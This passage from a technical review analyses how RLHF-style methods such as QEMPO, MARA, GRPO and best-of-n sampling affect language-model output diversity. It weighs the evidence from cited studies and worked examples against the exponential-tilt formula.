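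MARA found 4% to 12% more good molecules, but they were no more varied in structure. Its advantage in yield also depended on tuning. Across three values of one REINVENT setting, MARA had the higher average yield in 9 of 12 comparisons. As with the creative requests, it produced more distinct strings but not clearly a wider range of outputs.

### Maximizing entropy with a minimum quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the problem around. They look for the distribution with the highest entropy among those whose average reward is at least as high as the ordinary RLHF optimum's. The solution, which they call QEMPO, leaves out the reference model:

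π(y | x) ∝ exp(λ r(x, y))

Here λ is the multiplier that enforces the minimum reward. In the general formula this is β = 0 and η = 1/λ. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also requires that the divergence from the reference model be no greater than the ordinary optimum's. With multipliers λ_1 for the reward and λ_2 for the divergence, Pan and colleagues give its solution as

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(λ_2/(λ_2 + 1)) exp(λ_1 r(x, y)/(λ_2 + 1))

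As stated, the second problem cannot add entropy, because π* is the only model that meets both conditions. Any model that meets them has at least the reward of π* and at most its divergence, so it scores at least as well as π* on the RLHF objective, and π* is the unique optimum. QEMPO-KL can differ from RLHF only because Pan and colleagues choose the multipliers by hand. When it does differ, its optimum breaks at least one of the two conditions.

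With the paper's settings, QEMPO-KL is SPL with β = 0.01 and η = 0.014, which raises π_ref to the power 0.71 and gives a temperature of 1.4. The two methods also have identical losses for preference pairs, although the paper presents them as distinct.

Pan and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on preference pairs. They measured diversity as the average of lexical, semantic and syntactic scores, and had GPT-4o rate quality out of 10. Each cell gives diversity, then quality:

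| Model | Before training | RLHF, β = 0.01 | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

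QEMPO's outputs were more varied than RLHF's on all four models and at least as good, though on the two larger models the differences in quality are within the variation between runs. QEMPO-KL's outputs were also more varied on all four, but their quality fell below RLHF's on both Llama models. SPL did well on the Qwen models and badly on Llama 3.1 8B, where both quality and variety fell below the untrained model's. Pan and colleagues attribute this instability to SPL's separate weights for entropy and likelihood, but QEMPO-KL also has separate weights, so the gap between the two methods must come from the values of the weights or from other details of training.

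QEMPO's results are puzzling for the same reason as SPL's at high temperatures. QEMPO's exact optimum doesn't favor fluent text except where the reward model gives bad text a low score, yet the trained models scored well. They started from fluent models and trained for one pass through the data at a low learning rate, which probably kept them fluent even though the objective has no reference term.

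One comparison in the paper comes close to separating the two effects of η. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, QEMPO with 1/λ = 0.01 gives the reward the same weight as RLHF with β = 0.01, so the targets differ only in the power on π_ref, which is 0 for QEMPO and 1 for RLHF. Removing the reference term raised diversity from 40.4 to 43.6, with quality unchanged at 6.3. Making the reward ten times stronger (1/λ = 0.001) then lowered diversity to 41.8. Both changes affected diversity, but removing the reference term had the larger effect in this small model.

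Pan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on math problems. At first, entropy rose too far and reward fell sharply, because a model that earns no reward for an answer can still raise its objective by becoming more random. They solved this by rewarding entropy only when the answers were correct, which brings the method close to MARA. Both versions then matched RLHF with one attempt and outperformed it with more, especially on harder problems.

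### Exponents chosen for accuracy

In all these methods, the researchers set the power on π_ref in advance. Wang and colleagues instead fit it to data, using their tempered and tilted distribution. They sample up to 200 candidate responses from the model, without retraining it, and select among them with weighted scores.

In their multiple-choice experiment, an exponent near 0 on π_ref worked best when the reward was very accurate. QEMPO raises π_ref to the same power, but that exponent is safe in the experiment because the model can choose only among five letters.

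On grade-school math they scored each candidate with four small language models, including the one that wrote it. They fitted the four weights on 200 questions to make correct answers as likely as possible. A weight of 1 on the writer's own score means no temperature change. The fitted weights were below 1 for two models and above 1 for the other two:

| Model that wrote the candidates | Weight on its own score | Power on π_ref for a 200-token response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
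|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.04 | 0.995 | 43.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −2.36 | 0.98 | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.0 | 1.08 | 63.6% | 76.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8.82 | 1.04 | 81.5% | 83.9% |

The weights apply to average log-probability per token, which makes them less extreme than they look. The candidates already come from the reference model, so a weight w on the average score changes the power on a response of N tokens to 1 + (w − 1)/N. For 200 tokens, the power is between 0.98 and 1.08, so the method hardly changes the temperature of the reference model's distribution. The other models' scores matter too. Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four, received the largest weight in every case, and text to which it assigns high probability is likely to be fairly probable under the other models as well.

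Wang and colleagues did not measure diversity, and the exponent that maximizes accuracy can eliminate it. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and another 40% of the time. An exponent of about 1.4 gives the highest average accuracy. If the model instead answers the second question correctly 60% of the time, accuracy keeps rising as the exponent grows and the model approaches always giving its top answer, so no finite exponent is best. Fitted exponents therefore indicate where a model's confidence is reliable, but they don't measure how much variety it should keep.

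### Flattening the reference model or weakening the reward

We can compare the targets using the earlier four-response example, where the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the last two responses receive a reward of 1.

| Objective | Power on π_ref | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.487 | 0.162 | 1.25 |
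| Ordinary, β = 1 | 1 | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.303 | 0.101 | 1.30 |
| SPL, β = 0.5, η = 1 | 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.188 | 0.361 | 0.208 | 1.35 |
| QEMPO, 1/λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 1.06 |
| MARA, β = 0.5 | 0 for responses 3 and 4 | 0.166 | 0.099 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 1.26 |

Raising β only weakens the reward's effect. It leaves the third response three times as probable as the fourth and lowers the share of rewarded responses from 65% to 40%. SPL reduces the imbalance between the two but lowers the share from 65% to 57%. QEMPO and MARA make the two equally probable and raise the share to 88% and 73%, respectively. QEMPO still has the lowest entropy in the table because it nearly eliminates the unrewarded responses.

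However, QEMPO does not reduce the effect of differences in reward. If the third response earned 1 and the fourth 0.9, QEMPO with 1/λ = 0.01 would make the third 22,000 times as probable as the fourth, while MARA with a threshold of 0.9 would still make them equally probable. But MARA also discards real differences in quality above the threshold, so a threshold set too low would make mediocre responses as probable as excellent ones.

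The effect of simply raising β varies by task. On d'Aliberti and colleagues' planning task, a coefficient of 0.3 preserved variety, and the model solved 83% of the problems in eight attempts, slightly more than the 80% for the method that rehearsed earlier solutions. On the algebra task, the same coefficient hurt accuracy badly, and two correct answers still differed only 10% of the time.

None of these methods removes only the temperature-like part of the reward. Doing that would mean subtracting c log π_ref from the reward, which would make the target π_ref exp(s/β) and return the power on π_ref to 1. MARA and QEMPO go much further and take the power to 0. At β = 0.1, MARA gives the reward for good responses a slope of −0.1 against log π_ref, while the correlations considered earlier put the slope of an ordinary reward between about −0.01 and 0.03. Training that flattens the reference distribution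 can make a model more varied even if alignment never sharpened that distribution.

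## Whether trained models match the formula

The exponential tilt is the distribution a perfect optimizer would reach. A real training run stops after a limited number of steps, samples only a few responses to each prompt, and updates parameters shared by all prompts. A trained model can therefore miss the tilt for reasons unrelated to the reward, and a narrowing of its distribution that looks like a lower temperature may come from the training algorithm.

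### Two answers with the same reward

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. Since the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between the two numbers at every KL coefficient β. They trained with β from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. Most runs learned the format, but all except one ended up producing only one of the two numbers.

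Most of these runs settled on "1", which the original model already preferred. If that preference was strong, the formula could account for them. If the original odds were 50 to 1, for example, the optimum would give "1" 98% of the time, which is hard to tell from collapse. But the formula can't account for the runs that settled on "2", because equal rewards can't make the less likely answer the more likely one. An even split isn't too hard for the model to learn either, since many runs stayed close to even with MARA, whose target gives both numbers the same probability.

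The objective penalizes collapse only slightly. A model's score falls short of the best possible by β KL(π ‖ π*), as the derivation of the optimum showed. If the reference odds are 4 to 1 and β = 0.01, a model that always answers "1" loses 0.002 from a score of about 1, and one that always answers "2" loses 0.016. A trained model can therefore score within 2% of the maximum and still have the wrong distribution.

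Training matched the formula in GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, where the policy was a table of 100 probabilities. The policy started out uniform, and the reference distribution favored one correct answer over another by 15 to 1. After 3,000 steps the policy had the same 15-to-1 ratio, so the imbalance came from the KL penalty.

### How likely answers pull ahead

Policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, favors responses that are already likely. When the policy is a table, each step changes a response's score (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) in proportion to

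π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − average reward]

The factor π(y | x) appears because the model learns only from responses that it samples, and it samples likely ones more often. If two correct responses have the same reward, the likelier one therefore gets a larger increase. Sinha and colleagues use the same effect to explain collapse.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The table compares the model as it trains by ordinary gradient ascent, with no KL penalty or sampling noise, to the tilt that has the same accuracy.

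| Accuracy | A and B under gradient ascent | Ratio | A and B under the tilt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30%, 10% | 3 | 30%, 10% | 3 |
| 90% | 80%, 10% | 8 | 67.5%, 22.5% | 3 |
| 99% | 95%, 4% | 24 | 74%, 25% | 3 |

The reward says nothing about likelihood, but the trained model has sharpened the distribution over correct answers anyway.

If A and B started out exactly equal, this calculation would keep them equal. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that sampling noise is enough to separate them. The paper studies training without a KL penalty, where every mixture of correct answers is optimal. In any finite batch, one correct answer appears more often than another by chance. It gets a larger total update, so it's more likely to appear in the next batch too. In their simulation with three correct answers, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary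 one of them, even from a uniform start.

The loss is hard to reverse. If the model draws 16 responses per prompt and a correct answer has a probability of 0.5%, there is an 8% chance that it appears. When it doesn't appear, it gets no direct reinforcement, and its probability falls as other responses become more likely. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers. Across three models, this raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

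Training a neural network on one response also changes the probabilities of others, a complication that a table lacks. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses this effect to define a "strategy" as a group of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. In correct answers from a Qwen model, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods. Training can then favor a common method over an unusual one, because more of the sampled responses resemble it and each can raise its probability.

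### Correct proofs that became less likely

The clearest evidence of this bias in a language model comes from computer-checked mathematics. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempted proofs per theorem and a KL coefficient of 0.02. The proof checker gave every valid proof the same reward.

For this reward, the formula gives all valid proofs of one theorem the same multiplier. If the original model succeeds 25% of the time, the optimum multiplies the probability of each valid proof by about 4, however rare the proof was. The formula therefore predicts that every valid proof will become more likely, which can be checked directly.

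He et al. took the proofs sampled during training for the first 800 theorems and computed their probabilities under the original and trained models. They ranked each theorem's proofs by original probability and counted how often training had made the valid ones more likely. It usually had for valid proofs near the top of the ranking, but almost never for those near the bottom. The trained model solved more theorems than the original when both had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when both had several hundred.

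"Rewarding the Unlikely" attributes GRPO's neglect of rare proofs to the optimizer rather than the objective. GRPO stops reinforcing a response in a given batch once its probability has risen by a set proportion, so a rare proof could contribute as much to the objective as a common one with a smaller absolute increase in probability. But developers usually make only one update per batch, and the common proofs dominate it. With more updates, the common proofs reach the limit and later updates reinforce the rare ones. Making two updates per batch and raising the KL coefficient to 0.10 increased the number of theorems solved during training from 7,860 to 8,008. Adding a bonus for rare valid proofs brought it to 8,065. The original model solved 7,707 with the same number of attempts.

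### The KL penalty and early stopping

Many recent training runs have no KL penalty, so the tilt isn't their optimum. Restoring the penalty should help. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO-style training in a simplified model where a few recurring ways of reasoning compete. In that model, the penalty replaces collapse at the boundary with a single stable mixture. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, got a similar result in a 100-action simulation where two separate regions earned the same reward. GRPO kept both regions at every positive KL coefficient.

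Real models have matched the formula less well. The runs that collapsed onto 1 or 2 had a KL penalty. He et al. raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.02 to 0.10 without their other changes. This stopped the decline in performance at large numbers of attempts, but the model did not do much better than the original, and rare proofs still did not become more likely. In Huang, Xu and Li's experiments on two model families, accuracy under GRPO eventually fell suddenly with or without a KL penalty.

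Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration on the best strategy if its reward exceeds the next best's by enough relative to β. The exponential tilt concentrates under the same condition. The proof doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards, where the formula and the experiments disagree.

Training time may explain why the simulations and the larger runs differ. In the example of A and B, a KL penalty would eventually pull the ratio back from 24 to 3, but with a strength proportional to β. When β is small, the reward raises the ratio quickly and the penalty lowers it slowly. A simulation can run until it settles, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train language models to convergence.

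A model stopped early in training can still match the formula. Suppose each step multiplied every response's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a step size, and then renormalized. After t steps, the model would be exactly the tilt with β = 1/(ηt), even without a KL penalty, and stopping earlier would mean a larger β. Ordinary policy gradients don't follow this path because their updates have an extra factor of π(y | x).

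Some methods collapse because their target distribution is narrow, so better optimization wouldn't help. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study self-distillation, which trains a model using the token probabilities of a copy that is given a correct answer. The optimum is again a tilt, but the reward is how much more probable a response becomes when the model is given a correct answer. Responses that resemble the usual correct answer therefore score highest. In the simulation with two rewarded regions, this method collapsed onto one region at every KL coefficient.

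### Approximating the tilt without training

Researchers can bypass the optimizer by selecting among responses from the reference model. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score below y. If there are no ties, the chosen response has the distribution

π_ref(y | x) × n F(y)^(n−1)

The best-of-n distribution is an exponential tilt with reward log F(y) and β = 1/(n − 1). It therefore depends only on how responses rank, not on how much their rewards differ. It can multiply a response's probability by at most n, whereas a tilt at small β has no such limit.

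The other method keeps every response in a pool and weights each in proportion to exp(r/β), so that a draw from the weighted pool approximates a draw from π*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used both methods on the same pools, with 8,192 responses from an instruction-tuned Qwen model for each of 128 prompts. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a substitute for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons it had labeled. They then selected responses with the small models and scored them with the large one.

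Best-of-n and the weighted pools gave almost the same results. For each small reward model, Aouad and colleagues found the selection strength that gave the highest true reward, then measured how this peak grew with the number of comparisons, M. With the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for the weighted pools. With the largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%.

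Aouad and colleagues prove that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). A tilt reaches this limit exactly. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of 8.0 nats, which allows a gain of 4.0 standard deviations, and the best of 8,192 normal draws averages about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. So best-of-n gains only slightly less reward than an ideal tilt with the same divergence.

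Even a pool of 8,192 responses can represent only a fairly weak tilt. If all the weight falls on one response, the divergence from the pool is log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the tilt's divergence is 1/(2β²), which reaches 9.0 nats at β = 0.24. At β = 0.1 the divergence would be 50 nats, and the weighted pool would return the same few responses repeatedly. Real reward distributions aren't exactly normal, and the four that Aouad and colleagues plotted had shorter upper tails, so the lowest β the pool can represent could be somewhat below 0.24 in practice.

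Aouad and colleagues measured reward but not diversity, and they didn't train a model to compare with the pools. Such a comparison would test the optimizer directly, because at a β large enough for the pool to work, a model that had reached its optimum should produce the same rewards and diversity as the weighted pool.

### Regressing one model's log-probabilities on another's

Developers release some models in several versions, from the base model to the final aligned one. Researchers can apply the earlier test for a temperature change to such a pair, even if they don't know the reward. For responses that the reference model wrote to one prompt, they would fit the line

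log π(y | x) = a(x) + γ log π_ref(y | x) + residual

If training only lowered the temperature, every residual is zero, and the slope is above 1 and the same for every prompt.

A good fit could be misleading. Long responses have low log-probabilities under both models, so a sample of mixed lengths will produce a close fit whatever training did. Even among responses of equal length, a fit with a high R² can have large residuals. If the aligned model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 nats and the fitted line explains 95% of their variance, the typical residual is 4.5 nats, which is a factor of about 90 in the response's probability.

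The slope also depends on the choice of reference model. If the reference is the base model, the slope includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning raised probabilities to the power 1.5 and RLHF raised the result to the power 1.2, the regression would give a slope of 1.8.

None of the studies described so far fits this line to whole responses from a base model and its aligned version. The game-playing experiment from the beginning fitted one exponent to single moves, which tests a token-level temperature. Chen and colleagues found that preference training rarely reverses the order of two responses, which is compatible with a temperature change but also with any weak tilt.

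He and colleagues came closest to testing the formula, since they had the original and final probability of each whole proof. The ratios between the two varied enormously, with extreme outliers, so they analyzed ranks instead. This variation doesn't rule out a temperature change, because even an exponent of 1.2 would make the ratios for two proofs differ by a factor of about 400 if their original log-probabilities were 30 nats apart.

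The rank pattern looks like sharpening, because likely valid proofs gained probability and unlikely ones lost it. Separating sharpening from the effect of the reward would require comparing valid and invalid proofs that started out equally probable, since a temperature change would affect both equally. However, the analysis of ranks by He and colleagues covers only valid proofs.

### Calibration and temperature

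Multiple-choice questions are easier to study because the answer is one token. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that temperature scaling doesn't change a model's accuracy on them, so the test is whether it can correct the model's confidence.

Lowering the temperature makes a well-calibrated model overconfident, and RLHF can have the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that the model was less well calibrated after RLHF, with more of its probability concentrated on its preferred answers. However, restoring calibration with a single higher temperature would not prove that RLHF had lowered the temperature.

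Even if a single temperature restores an aligned model's calibration, alignment may have done more than change the temperature, because calibration is an average over questions. Suppose a base model is 90% confident on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 60% confident on the rest, and is right that often. After alignment it ranks the same answers first but is 90% confident on all of them. It is overconfident, because it is still right only 75% of the time overall. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence from 90% to 75%, which makes it perfectly calibrated. But it is still equally confident on the easy and hard questions, unlike the base model, and no single temperature could have produced the aligned model from the base model.

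A stricter test compares whole distributions of answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) measured the distance between a Llama model's distributions and target distributions. The average distance was 0.22 before any adjustment, 0.17 with the best single temperature, and 0.11 with a separate temperature for each question. Fine-tuning reached 0.13 on new questions, so a single temperature achieved a little over half of fine-tuning's improvement. Separate temperatures did slightly better than fine-tuning, but only because the researchers chose each one using the target distribution for that question.

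Separate temperatures don't always work so well. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, even choosing the best temperature for each of 36 prompts afterwards did not match fine-tuning. Raising the base models' temperature could not make low-ranked outputs more likely without also making invalid ones more likely. At T = 3, no more than 30% of any model's outputs were valid. Neither study tested RLHF.

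### How much each training stage contributes

The formula covers only the last part of training, from the reference model onward. If most of the diversity disappears during supervised fine-tuning, the formula can't explain that loss, however well RLHF follows it.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post by members of the AI safety company Conjecture, raised this objection early. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples without RLHF, but revealed this only after other posts had blamed RLHF for the model's narrow outputs. Conjecture's post compared that model with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and with a base model. When one prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the fine-tuned model concentrated on "97", but the RLHF model did not. Across a handful of prompts, no model consistently had the lowest entropy.

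Conjecture measured the entropy of only one token. A commenter objected that a model could have many options at each step and still end up in the same place, and recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. The KL penalty does limit how far entropy can fall, as the post also argues, but at common values of β the divergence can reach tens of nats, which leaves room for a very large loss of entropy.

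Evidence from whole responses varies by task. Skobelev and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, RLHF reduced the diversity of summaries, both for a single input and across inputs, but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed diversity through every stage of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. "Think" is the version that reasons at length before answering, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" skips SFT and DPO. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's:

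| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

For Think, SFT accounts for the entire net loss. For Instruct, DPO accounts for about a third of the loss (23 of 66 points). DPO is the only stage here meant to produce a preference tilt. The reinforcement-learning stage for Think and Instruct used automatic checks and no KL penalty, so it doesn't test the RLHF formula.

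The SFT data matter more than the method. SFT trained Think on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. For Instruct, a second round of SFT started from the fine-tuned Think model and used a broader set of sources, which raised diversity from 38% to 62%. The amount of diversity DPO removed also depended on how much remained after SFT.

RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a collapse, though its models may have changed less. On story writing, they kept nearly all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of their comparisons with it. The final Think and Instruct models won over 97% of theirs.

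A lower temperature alone doesn't explain how the stories changed. Between the base model and the final Think model, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but the variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Sharpening a distribution would normally reduce both, so training must have moved probability toward text that the base model seldom wrote.

Part of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained on tests of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on one set of programming problems. The tilt explains the loss of wrong answers, but not the narrowing among correct answers with equal rewards.

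Skobelev and colleagues explain why SFT can move diversity in either direction. They prove that a model's match rate (the chance that two of its outputs agree) differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that has learned its target well must therefore be about as varied as the target. With too few examples, SFT can still make a model's outputs less varied. One Qwen model's match rate on a US social survey started close to the human rate, rose to 2.2 times that rate early in fine-tuning, and then came back down. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys.
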